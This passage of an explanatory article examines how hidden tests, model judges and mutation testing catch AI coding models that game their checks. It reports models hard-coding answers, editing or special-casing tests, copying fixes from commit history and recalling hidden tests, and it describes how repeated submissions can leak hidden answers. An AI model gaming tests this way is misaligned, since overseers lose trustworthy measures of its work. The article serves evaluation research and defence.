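| Claude's solutions that passed the visible tests | Also passed the hidden tests | Failed a hidden test |
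|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 61 | 2 |
| Shortcut that can't solve the problem in general | 3 | 3 |
| Hard-coded answers | 0 | 1 |

Seven of the 70 solutions were bad, or 10%. After the hidden tests, 3 of the remaining 64 were bad, or about 5%. The hidden tests also rejected 2 of the 63 legitimate solutions, about 3%.

Even that may overstate how many correct attempts the hidden tests rejected. Both rejected attempts used algorithms that were too slow, and contest problems normally require a program to finish within a time limit. If those attempts count as wrong, the bad share fell from 13% to 5% and the hidden tests rejected nothing correct. Either way, the counts are too small to support a stronger claim than "roughly halved".

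A typical shortcut in this study solves small inputs properly and returns a fixed guess, such as 0, for large ones. Three shortcuts survived, which Gabor and colleagues attribute to a poor spread of test cases in the original suite. The hidden 30% came from the same suite, so it had the same weakness, as did the lists of small numbers in the `list(set(xs))` example.

The hidden tests caught much less when GPT-5, working in Codex, wrote the solutions. They rejected two of the 114 that had passed the visible tests, one with hard-coded answers and one that missed an edge case.

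### What hiding the tests costs

Hiding tests from the solver makes them harder to exploit, but it also keeps the solver from learning from them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured both effects using tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. They took problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified and had a model alter the tests to contradict the specification, for example by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3. The prompt told the solver to follow the specification and to stop and report a faulty test. Any solution that passed must have broken the specification, so they could count cheating without reading the code.

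The eight models tested were all from 2025 or slightly earlier and included GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. When models could see and edit the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer, and on 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks. Most models cheated in several ways, from changing the tests to writing code that recognised them. Letting a model resubmit after a failure raised the average score on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and raised cheating on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

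Hiding the tests brought cheating on the SWE-bench tasks close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored the models' scores on the ordinary tasks and kept them from gaining by editing the tests, but they could still write code that singled out the test cases. Read-only access made the most difference for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing the tests.

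Unsurprisingly, hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, because a model can hardly satisfy an absurd expected answer that it has never seen. The experiment can't show how many honest errors hidden tests would catch, because its altered tests are wrong and would reject every correct program.

Hiding the tests probably lowers legitimate scores because visible tests contain details that the specification leaves out, such as the name of a function or the exact wording of an error message. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a project in stages, offers some support. Of 1,304 stages that failed the hidden tests, 236 failed because the tests would not compile against the agent's code. About 140 of these were caused by mismatched interfaces, such as a missing name or a parameter of the wrong type. Some of that code may have worked apart from the mismatch. Hidden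 tests therefore need a specification that states every name they rely on. Unfair or leaked hidden tests cause further problems.

Agents can write their own tests, but these turned out to be a poor substitute for hidden tests. *FeatureArc* compared attempts at the same stage of the same task. The pass rate on hidden tests was 52.9% when the agent's own final tests had passed and 47.9% when they had failed.

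A compromise is to hide the tests but report whether they passed. Ahmed and colleagues tried this in their repair loop. With only a pass or fail signal, the loop rescued 14 patches, compared with 22 when the model could read the test. Of the 14, 8 (57%) were still wrong, compared with 64% of the 22, a difference well within the noise for such small samples.

Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks with visible tests. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the LiveCodeBench tasks in late 2026 and found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. The weakest model cheated the least, so capability alone doesn't predict the rate. *The Memory Trap* (2026) used 348 of the benchmark's SWE-bench tasks and also found that recent Claude models cheated, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2025 because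 the prompts and tools differ.

### Having a model read the code

Hidden tests check a program's behaviour on a few inputs, but someone reading the code can spot a lookup table immediately. Researchers have begun to use language models to read the code. In *EvilGenie*, a model judge received the problem and the final code and classified the solution as gaming, a shortcut or a legitimate attempt. Gabor and colleagues found that this worked better than hidden tests, which added very little once a judge had read the code. On the 145 sound problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes as judges, and GPT-5's only mistake was one false alarm.

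That result rests on only 12 instances of gaming among 308 submissions, and only about four of those were on the sound problems. People reviewed only the submissions that a detector had flagged and a sample of the rest, so a trick that fooled every detector would probably have counted as legitimate. Contest solutions are also short, which makes them easy to read.

Judges did worse on larger projects. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 read the records of successful cheating. The judges caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. One case they missed involved a task to make Django use the new names for two database settings. The altered test expected the old name to take priority. The agent followed the test and explained this as backward compatibility, which the judge accepted.

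Newer judges may be better. In Ghosh's experiments on LiveCodeBench tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55 cheats, but those were again short programs with obvious special cases. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that judges tended to attribute an agent's deliberately degraded solutions to poor engineering, even after the researchers gave them a more pointed prompt. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 did best on that collection of 517 records, detecting 63% of the hacks.

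A judge that looks for gaming also has no reason to flag `list(set(xs))`, which is an honest attempt at the task. Hidden tests reject a wrong program whatever its author intended, if one of the inputs exposes the error. They are easy to rerun, and a plausible comment in the code can't change their result. Gabor and colleagues suggest using them as a filter so that the judge has fewer solutions to read.

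Zhang and colleagues did much the same with their GPU kernels. After the hidden inputs removed the failures, 453 kernels still appeared faster than the reference. Two models read each kernel's code and agreed that six were hacks. A person checked the six, cleared two as normal optimisation for a known input size, and confirmed four. The researchers then removed the test inputs from the prompt and had the models write those four kernels again, and none of the hacks still worked.

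## When do hidden tests fail?

Hidden tests fail in two main ways. Some reject correct programs because they require something that isn't in the specification. Others stop being hidden because a model saw the answers in its training data or worked them out from the results of earlier submissions.

### Tests that require more than the specification

A hidden test is fair only if the specification states everything the test requires. *Relic* (2026) states the rule as "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If a specification asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, the tester can grade it on a JSON file the solver has never seen, but not on a YAML file. For the distinct-numbers function, `[1000, 1]` is a fair hidden test because the specification covers every list of numbers.

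OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that at least 59.4% of the tasks it audited (82 of 138) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. The 138 were chosen from the benchmark's 500 tasks because o3, a 2025 model, had not solved them consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. On 49 tasks the tests were too *narrow*, accepting one particular implementation and rejecting others that worked. On 26 they were too *wide*, checking behaviour that the task description left out. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

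One of the narrow tests came from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asked for Pylint's diagram-drawing program to read type annotations. The original developer added a function called `get_annotation`, and the project's tests import it by name. The issue never mentions that name, so a solution that does the same work in a differently named function crashes before any test runs. A task from SymPy had tests that were too wide. The original pull request fixed three bugs in one function, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

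These faults remained after an earlier review. When OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in 2024, three engineers read each of 1,699 candidates to remove tasks with this kind of problem.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement and withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter went through all 731 public tasks, with their tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286. Agents built on Codex then inspected each flagged project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed every flagged task and marked 249, or 34.1%. The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. It sorted the faults into four types:

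- *Overly strict tests* enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify.
- *Underspecified prompts* omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a solver couldn't reasonably infer.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point the solver toward the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

In one task, a program had to write out a table of contents as text. The prompt's examples had one space before a dividing bar, but the hidden tests expected two, so a model that followed the prompt exactly would fail.

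The February audit found faults in 59.4% of 138 selected SWE-bench Verified tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The 30% for Pro is a share of all 731 tasks, so comparing it with the 59.4% doesn't show that Pro was the sounder benchmark. OpenAI chose the February tasks from those that models had failed, so the audit would catch tests that were too strict but mostly miss tests that were too weak, because weak tests let models pass. The July filter could flag both kinds.

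Weak tests also explain most of the difference between the two July reviews. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Without those tasks, the engineers' total is 24.7% and the agents' is 23.3%. Both reviews therefore suggest that a correct solution could fail on roughly a quarter of Pro's tasks.

However, deleting every test of an unstated requirement would go too far, because, as Yao and colleagues point out, task writers routinely leave out what they expect any reader to infer. In their audits, they counted a requirement as explicit only if a model could quote a clause of the prompt that states it. Testers could apply the same check to their hidden tests, then decide case by case whether a reader could have inferred the requirements that the prompt doesn't state. OpenAI's agents settled some of these cases by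 reading nearby code to learn the project's conventions.

Before the July audit, the best models' pass rate on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a quarter of the tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored much above 75%, so some of the faulty tasks must be passable. A model might pass one because it happens to follow the original developer's conventions or because it has memorized the answer.

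### Answers in the training data

In the February audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, used a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An unfair hidden test can therefore favour a model that has seen the project's later history over one that solves the task from the description.

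SWE-bench keeps its tests out of the solver's folder, but the tests and fixes are in public repositories, which developers collect as training data. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchChecker* that The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, contained over 85% of the source projects behind six bug-fixing benchmarks. More than half of the benchmarks' fixes were still in those projects' code. Their tool flags tasks whose project a model has probably trained on and whose fix was in the code before the model's training cutoff. After they removed these tasks, the ten best submissions' solve rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by over 20% relative to their original rates. The drop shrank from 40% for models from 2023 to 5% for models from 2025. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because the remaining tasks may also be harder for other reasons.

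OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about SWE-bench Verified tasks over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected pattern for validating usernames when given little more than a task's identifier.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a model recalling hidden tests. Schaeffer and Räuker had found that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 kept following the original rule. A replication with the larger Kimi K3.1 Pro found possible recall on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3.

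In one example, the model listed the vocal ranges that a hidden test used to check a four-part harmony. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, so the model could have guessed them. An automatic judge also did the counting. But guessing from general knowledge doesn't explain why a model would keep applying a rule after the task contradicted it.

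The same study found more direct evidence in base models, which developers release before training them to follow instructions. After answering a question from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other problems from the set with their reference solutions. It reproduced 96% of the set this way, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers gave each model no credit for the examples it had reproduced, ERNIE's average score on 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of four models. That adjustment probably overcorrects, since ERNIE might have solved some of those examples anyway.

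A memorised fix is usually correct, so the harm comes when a programmer uses the model's score to predict how it will do on unseen private code. A memorised test rule does more harm to the check itself, because the model can satisfy the rule without meeting the rest of the requirement. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes that a fresh task can have weak tests, and that a strong test suite can grade a task whose solution was in the training data. Contamination and weak tests are therefore separate problems, and fixing one doesn't fix the other.

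A solver can also find the answer while it works. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Removing that history from the solver's folder and blocking internet access would prevent this copying, but would not remove solutions the model has already memorized.

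### What each submission gives away

A model that has never seen the project can still learn the answers to hidden tests through repeated submissions. Suppose there are *m* hidden tests, each with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a given list contains duplicates. The solver knows the questions but not the answers, and tries to learn the answers without solving anything.

If the loop reports the result of every test, the solver submits "yes" to all of them. Every failed test must have the answer "no", so one submission reveals all *m* answers.

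If the loop reports only the total score, the solver again starts with "yes" everywhere and notes the score. It then changes one answer to "no" and resubmits. If the score rises, the correct answer is "no", and if it falls, the correct answer is "yes". Finding every answer this way takes *m* submissions, including the first, because the solver can work out the last answer from the starting score and the other answers.

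If the loop reports only whether the whole suite passed, a failure rules out just one of the 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible combinations. With 100 tests, the difference is enormous:

| Feedback after each submission | Submissions needed to learn 100 random answers |
|---|---|
| Result of every test | 1 |
| Number of the first failed test | about 50 |
| Total score | 100 with the simple method |
| Pass or fail only | about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> |

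The 50 in the second row is the expected number of "no" answers. If the solver answers "yes" wherever it doesn't know, each failure reveals the next "no".

A solver can learn more from each score by changing several answers at once. Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, connect this problem to Mastermind, a game in which a player guesses a hidden code and learns how many positions are right. A score on 100 tests has 101 possible values, so it gives less than 7 bits of information, and no method can guarantee finding all 100 answers in fewer than 16 submissions.

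A pass or fail verdict gives the solver at most one bit of information, and close to a full bit only when both results are about equally likely. That can happen once the solver has a nearly correct program. Suppose it has a correct `distinct` function and changes it to return the wrong answer for any list longer than ten. If that version fails, the solver learns that at least one hidden list is longer than ten. A solver could use this method to learn about the hidden inputs as well as the answers.

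### How many retries are safe?

We can bound the damage that retries do when the solver sees only pass or fail. Suppose the tester draws 100 hidden tests at random from a large pool, and every wrong program fails at least 5% of the tests in it. A wrong program written without any knowledge of the draw passes all 100 tests with probability at most β = 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%.

Now let the loop run until a program passes. When the solver writes its tenth program, all it has learned from the hidden tests is that the first nine failed. It would have received the same nine messages for any draw that got this far, so it can't have fitted the tenth program to particular tests. Each attempt therefore adds at most β to the chance of accepting a wrong program, and after *k* attempts the chance is at most

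*k* × β.

This limit is about 6% after ten attempts and 60% after a hundred. If the loop instead reports a score after the first failure, the solver could have a different second program ready for each of the 101 possible scores. The chance that one of these would pass is at most 101 × β, or about 60%, so one score can weaken the guarantee as much as a hundred failures reported without scores.

These are upper limits, and a real solver would rarely use the feedback so efficiently. They also depend on the pool. If every list in the pool contains only small numbers, `list(set(xs))` passes on the first attempt, and limiting retries makes no difference.

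*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies this kind of counting to a problem in statistics. An analyst fits a model to training data and checks it on a *holdout set*, which is data set aside for testing. If the analyst revises the model after each check, the holdout set gradually becomes training data. If everything the analyst has learned from the holdout set fits in *k* bits, there are at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible histories, so the chance of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>.

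In their experiment, each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, so no rule could do better than chance on new data. The simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training and holdout data, then combined the 500 strongest into a rule. That rule appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets.

Their remedy, the *reusable holdout*, answers questions about the holdout set through an algorithm called Thresholdout. When the training and holdout results are close, Thresholdout returns the training result, which the analyst already has. When they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment, this prevented the false accuracy. The number of safe uses grows roughly with the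 square of the size of the holdout set (Hardt, 2015, *The reusable holdout*).

Public leaderboards leak information in the same way. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which a competitor submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. After *k* submissions against *n* hidden labels, the public score exceeds chance by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*), although the competitor has learned nothing about the task. The paper's alternative leaderboard, also called the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score.

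These methods suit competitions with thousands of hidden examples, whereas a programming task may have only a few dozen tests. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that the Ladder overfits severely when the hidden set is small. But Acharya and Suresh note that well-known image benchmarks have held up well despite years of reuse. One reason may be that each image has many possible labels, which slows the leak. Most programming tests also have far more than two possible answers, so the yes-or-no calculation is close to a worst case.

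This suggests setting a limit on hidden-test submissions before starting a retry loop, and recording how many submissions it took to get an accepted program. A program that passed on the second attempt deserves more trust than one that passed on the eightieth.

The solver should get most of its feedback from visible tests, which it can run without limit, and little from the hidden ones. Current practice varies widely. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), the agent submits when it decides it has finished and never receives the verdict. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) includes a loop that allows up to eight resubmissions and returns the verdict, the number of the failing test and a score. Returning only pass or fail is a reasonable compromise, although Ahmed and colleagues' repair loop rescued fewer patches that way than when the model could read the test.

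If the solver needs more detail, the tester can show it the failing test and replace that test with a new hidden one. Competitions also keep a separate test set that gives no feedback until the end, as Kaggle does with its private leaderboard. A loop can likewise hold back a few tests and run them only once, on the program it is about to accept. If that program fails, the tester needs a new final set before the next attempt.

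*Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark of how agents learn new skills, uses several of these precautions. It rounds scores, limits each submitter's runs and can retire its hidden rules. Its designers acknowledge that only using new rules for every run would eliminate the leak.

### What hidden tests cost

Project tests from existing pull requests are easy to collect but take a lot of work to check. Selecting SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 reviews, three for each of 1,699 tasks. The February audit added at least 828 more, and having five engineers check each flagged Pro task added another 1,430. Both audits only looked for faults, so repairing the tests would take further work. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so anyone else has to repeat the work to find the broken ones. The July audit used agents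 for part of the reviewing, which should reduce the human work needed for later audits.

Hidden tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after 18 months. Benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench collect new problems with dates, so that testers can pick ones published after a model's training cutoff. If a model scores lower on the newer problems, it may have memorised the old ones, or the new ones may be harder.

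Matching the difficulty of hidden tests to that of public ones takes extra work. For one track of *Continual-ARC*, agents using Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 candidate puzzle games for the hidden tests. On the first 22, the model that the track evaluates solved 19% of the levels, compared with 28% on the public games. It solved no levels in eight games, so the designers made those easier without changing the rules.

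Models have made tests easier to write, but the new tests need checking too. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in 2026, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but not read. Another agent wrote the hidden tests. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the benchmark's builders kept a test only if the original program passed it and a dummy program failed it. These checks run automatically, but they are weak, because a test that rejects a dummy program can still accept one with a small bug.

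## What does a mutation score say about a test suite?

A hidden test is useful only if it fails on wrong programs, and testers rarely have many wrong programs to try it on. Mutation testing creates them. The tester starts from a program believed to be correct, usually the reference solution, and a tool makes many copies with one small deliberate fault in each. These copies are the mutants. The procedure has four steps:

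1. Run the test suite on the original program. Every test must pass.
2. Apply *mutation operators*, which are rules for making small changes. Common ones swap `+` for `-` or `<` for `<=`, change a constant, negate a condition or delete a statement.
3. Run the suite on each mutant. If any test fails, the suite has *killed* the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has *survived*.
4. Read the survivors. Each one either points to a missing test or behaves exactly like the original, in which case no test could kill it.

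The *mutation score* is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that some test could kill.

### Three mutants of one line

The correct program for the distinct-numbers task has a single line, `return sorted(set(xs))`. Here are three mutants of it, with their outputs on the three visible tests:

| Mutant | `[3, 1, 2]` | `[2, 2]` | `[]` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(xs)`, without the de-duplication | `[1, 2, 3]` | `[2, 2]` | `[]` | killed |
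| `sorted(set(xs), reverse=True)`, in reverse order | `[3, 2, 1]` | `[2]` | `[]` | killed |
| `list(set(xs))`, without the sort | `[1, 2, 3]` | `[2]` | `[]` | survives |

The score is 2/3. The surviving mutant is the same honest error that passed the visible tests, so the tester learns about the gap before any solver submits that program. The tester can close the gap by adding an input on which the mutant and the original give different answers, such as the list `[1000, 1]`. This kills the mutant and raises the score to 3/3.

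A test suite with a perfect mutation score can still pass a wrong program. The earlier program that sorts only lists without duplicates passes all four tests, because none of them requires both sorting and de-duplication. If the tester had killed the surviving mutant with `[1000, 1, 1000]` instead, the suite would also have caught that program, but its score would still have been 3/3.

The score also depends on the choice of mutants. A conventional tool would probably have made no mutants of this line, which has no constant, operator or condition to change. Tools usually don't delete statements that control the flow of a program, such as `return`, according to Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*

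### What line coverage misses

The usual measure of a test suite is *line coverage*, the fraction of the program's lines that the tests execute. *Branch coverage* is stricter and measures whether the tests have taken both outcomes of every decision. The `distinct` function has one line and no decisions, so the empty-list test alone gives it full coverage on both measures. That test kills none of the three mutants, since they all return an empty list for that input too. Coverage measures which code ran, and a test can run code without checking the result.

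Language models often write tests with this weakness. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a generated suite for one Java problem that reached 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of only 4%. In another problem, a date-validation function rejected any day in April below 1. One mutant changed `day < 1` to `day <= 1`, so it wrongly rejected 1 April. The model's tests tended to use day 0, which both versions reject, or days well inside the month, which both accept. Only a test on 1 April kills that mutant.

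MutGen prompts the model with the surviving mutants and asks for tests that kill them. It reached mutation scores of about 89% on two collections of Java problems. SWE-ABS also uses mutants to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench, and researchers use them to check formal specifications.

Coverage can also be too high across all suites to separate good ones from bad ones. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) had ten model configurations write tests for 100 Python classes, using four prompts. Coverage was close to its maximum for every combination of configuration and prompt, while the average mutation scores of the ten configurations ranged from 90.2% to 96.2%. The human-written suites scored 88.3%, but this doesn't show that the models write better tests than people, because the suites ran successfully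 on different sets of classes.

### Mutants that no test can kill

Some changes to a program's text leave its behaviour alone. The university course notes *Lecture 2* give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```java
public int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b) return a;
    return b;
}
```

Changing `<` to `<=` affects the comparison only when `a` equals `b`, and then the function returns the same number either way. This is an *equivalent mutant*, which no test can detect. A tester who mistakes it for a gap in the suite can spend a long time trying to write a test that catches it.

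No algorithm can identify all equivalent mutants, for the same reason that no checker can decide every question about what programs do, so people have to judge the hard cases. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10–15% of the mutants made by rule-based tools are usually equivalent. If the tester counts these, a suite that kills all the others scores only 85–90%.

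Published scores differ in how they treat equivalent mutants. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, remove duplicate mutants but keep equivalent ones, on the grounds that they are rare. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) excluded equivalent mutants exhaustively in only two of its four modules, and warns that comparing its percentages with another paper's is meaningless unless both state what they did. A score of 88% could therefore come from an excellent suite or from one with real gaps. Comparing two suites on the same mutants is safer, because the equivalent ones lower both scores by the same factor and don't change their order.

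### Do small faults stand in for real ones?

Catching artificial faults is useful only if it shows that tests will catch other faults too. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward argued in 1978 that tests which catch small faults will also catch larger ones, an assumption known as the *coupling effect*. They also assumed that programmers write programs that are close to correct. This second assumption is doubtful for a solver that games its tests, because a lookup table is far from the correct program but can pass a suite with a perfect mutation score.

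Just and colleagues tested the coupling effect on 357 real bugs that developers had fixed in five large Java programs. For each bug, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposed it. If mutants are a good substitute for bugs, the suite with the added test should also kill more mutants. They made 480 comparisons because some bugs had several such tests. Adding the test raised the mutation score in 362 comparisons (75%) but raised line coverage in only 222 (46%). Of the 258 added tests that ran no new lines, 153 (59%) still killed more mutants.

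Counted by bug, 73% were coupled to at least one mutant. For the other 95 bugs, the test that exposed the bug killed no additional mutant. The researchers read these bugs and sorted them by cause:

- For 25 bugs, a stronger version of an existing operator would have helped. In one, the programmer had passed a function's arguments in the wrong order.
- For 7 bugs, a new operator would have helped. Four of these came from a forgotten function call, such as one that makes text safe to insert into a web page. Leaving out the sort in `distinct` is a similar mistake.
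- For 63 bugs, or about 18% of all 357, they could think of no operator that would produce a related mutant.

The match was also weak where it existed. An added test that ran no new lines killed only two more mutants on average, out of all those the tool had made, so catching a single bug barely changes the score.

*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) points out that the usual way of relating mutation scores to bugs can mislead, because a larger suite kills more mutants and finds more bugs simply by having more tests. The score and the number of bugs found can therefore rise together even if the score adds no information beyond the size of the suite.

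To separate the effect of suite size from that of mutation score, they collected a large pool of tests for 231 bugs in Java programs and 68 in C programs, and drew thousands of random suites from it for each bug. When the suites varied in size, the correlation between mutation score and finding the bug was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When the suites were all the same size, it fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

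In the same experiment, however, suites in the top tenth by mutation score found the bug significantly more often than suites of equal size in general for 138 of the 231 Java bugs and 59 of the 68 C bugs. For those bugs, the average improvement was 11% in Java and 46% in C. The researchers compared individual mutants with the bugs and found a likely reason why the score still predicted little across the whole range. Most bugs had at least one mutant that behaved very much like them, but fewer than 1% of the mutants did so, and the rest added noise to the score.

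This makes the list of surviving mutants more useful to a tester than the percentage. Going from 60% to 70% may mean little, because the extra tests may have killed only mutants that don't resemble real bugs. But working through the survivors until few are left seems to catch more bugs.

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (Leith, 2026) shows how far a mutation score can be from the rate of catching real bugs. The study sampled tests that were added together with a code change, from a tool written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from the human-written projects Django and pandas. When each change was undone, 95–98% of the tests failed. Leith then planted small faults in the code those changes had touched, and the tests killed only 45–53% of the mutants. The first figure somewhat overstates the quality of the tests because developers often write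 a test with that particular change in mind, while the second understates it because a single test isn't meant to check everything in the code around it. Leith concludes that a kill rate has no validated absolute scale and is useful mainly for ranking.

Better mutants might narrow the gap. Wang, Deng and their co-authors trained language models on mutants that resembled real bugs, and put similar past bugs into the prompt. One resulting mutant made a chart program count columns instead of rows, a mistake a person might make. In a trial on 1,991 real Java bugs, tests that exposed the bug also detected the generated mutants for 92.6% of the bugs, compared with 57.9% for an earlier method that also used a language model. The 92.6% isn't comparable with the 73% from Just and colleagues, who asked whether a test killed mutants that the rest of the suite had missed.

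### Tests that models write

The 2014 and 2018 studies used tests that people or older tools had written. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the analysis with more than 100,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods, each of which had once contained a real bug. Each model saw the corrected method, and a suite counted as detecting the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

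The size of the suite mattered little here, perhaps because a model writes as many tests as the method seems to need. Across the 13 configurations of the 11 models, the average mutation score correlated strongly with the share of bugs detected (0.86), but the correlation was weak among suites from the same model. The score can therefore help a tester choose a model to write the tests, but it is little help in choosing among that model's suites.

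Average branch coverage also had a correlation of 0.86 in the comparison between models, and it takes much less computation to measure. When the researchers counted only mutants on lines that the tests reached, the correlation with mutation score dropped to 0.49 and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the score's predictive value in this comparison may have come from coverage.

All of this assumes that the program under test is correct. When Zhao, Zhou and Cohen showed the models the buggy version, coverage stopped predicting which bugs the tests would find. They couldn't use mutation testing, because it requires a suite that passes on the program, and any test that exposes the bug fails. One method was supposed to compare two pieces of text by content, but its buggy version returned "false" when Java stored them as different types of object. A model that read this code wrote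 a test expecting "false".

Such tests can score well under mutation testing. If the expected answers for the distinct-numbers task come from running `list(set(xs))`, the correct program, `sorted(set(xs))`, is one small change away and counts as a mutant. The suite kills this mutant, which raises the score.

### Hard faults in model-written code

This situation often arises in a retry loop, because a model writes both the program and its tests. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language models generated code?*, measured how well mutation testing and coverage work there. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 Python programs for tasks from four benchmarks. Half of the prompts were deliberately vague or incomplete, to produce more varied mistakes. The researchers compared each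 program's outputs with those of a reference solution and found that 73,785 were faulty.

They then discarded 43,272 programs whose faults were easy to detect, meaning that they gave a wrong output on at least a quarter of the available tests, and kept only the hardest fault from each model on each task. The results cover only the 6,066 faults that remained, and any reasonable suite would do much better on the full set.

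A model then wrote a large pool of tests for the faulty programs. The researchers drew tests from the pool at random, keeping each one that raised the chosen measure (coverage or mutation score), until the selected suite matched the whole pool on that measure. They did this 100 times for each fault and each measure, and counted how often the suite triggered the fault and how often it detected the fault. A suite *triggers* a fault if one of its inputs makes the program give a different output from the reference solution. It *detects* the fault if a test also reports that output as wrong.

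The paper reports simple averages over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Weighting each combination by its number of faults, using the paper's own tables, changes the figures somewhat:

| Suites chosen for | Triggered, simple average | Triggered, weighted | Detected, simple average | Detected, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 33% | 37% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Branch coverage | 39% | 44% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
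| Mutation score | 32% | 40% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, mutation testing marginally outperforms the coverage measures at both triggering and detecting faults. In the paper's tables, however, branch coverage leads on both averages for triggering, and mutation testing has a small lead in detection only on the weighted average. The order also changed between benchmarks. On MBPP, a set of short beginner problems, branch coverage triggered 50% of the faults and mutation testing 27%, while mutation testing did better on BigCodeBench for three of the five models. When the researchers compared suites of equal size, none of the measures did much better than choosing tests at random.

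The gap between triggering and detecting is far larger than any difference between the measures. The suites often contained an input on which the program failed, but the expected answer in the test was wrong or too weak to show it. Hamidi and colleagues' mutation score can't reveal this problem, because they count a mutant as killed when its output differs from the original's, even if no test fails. Just and colleagues counted a mutant as killed only if a test failed.

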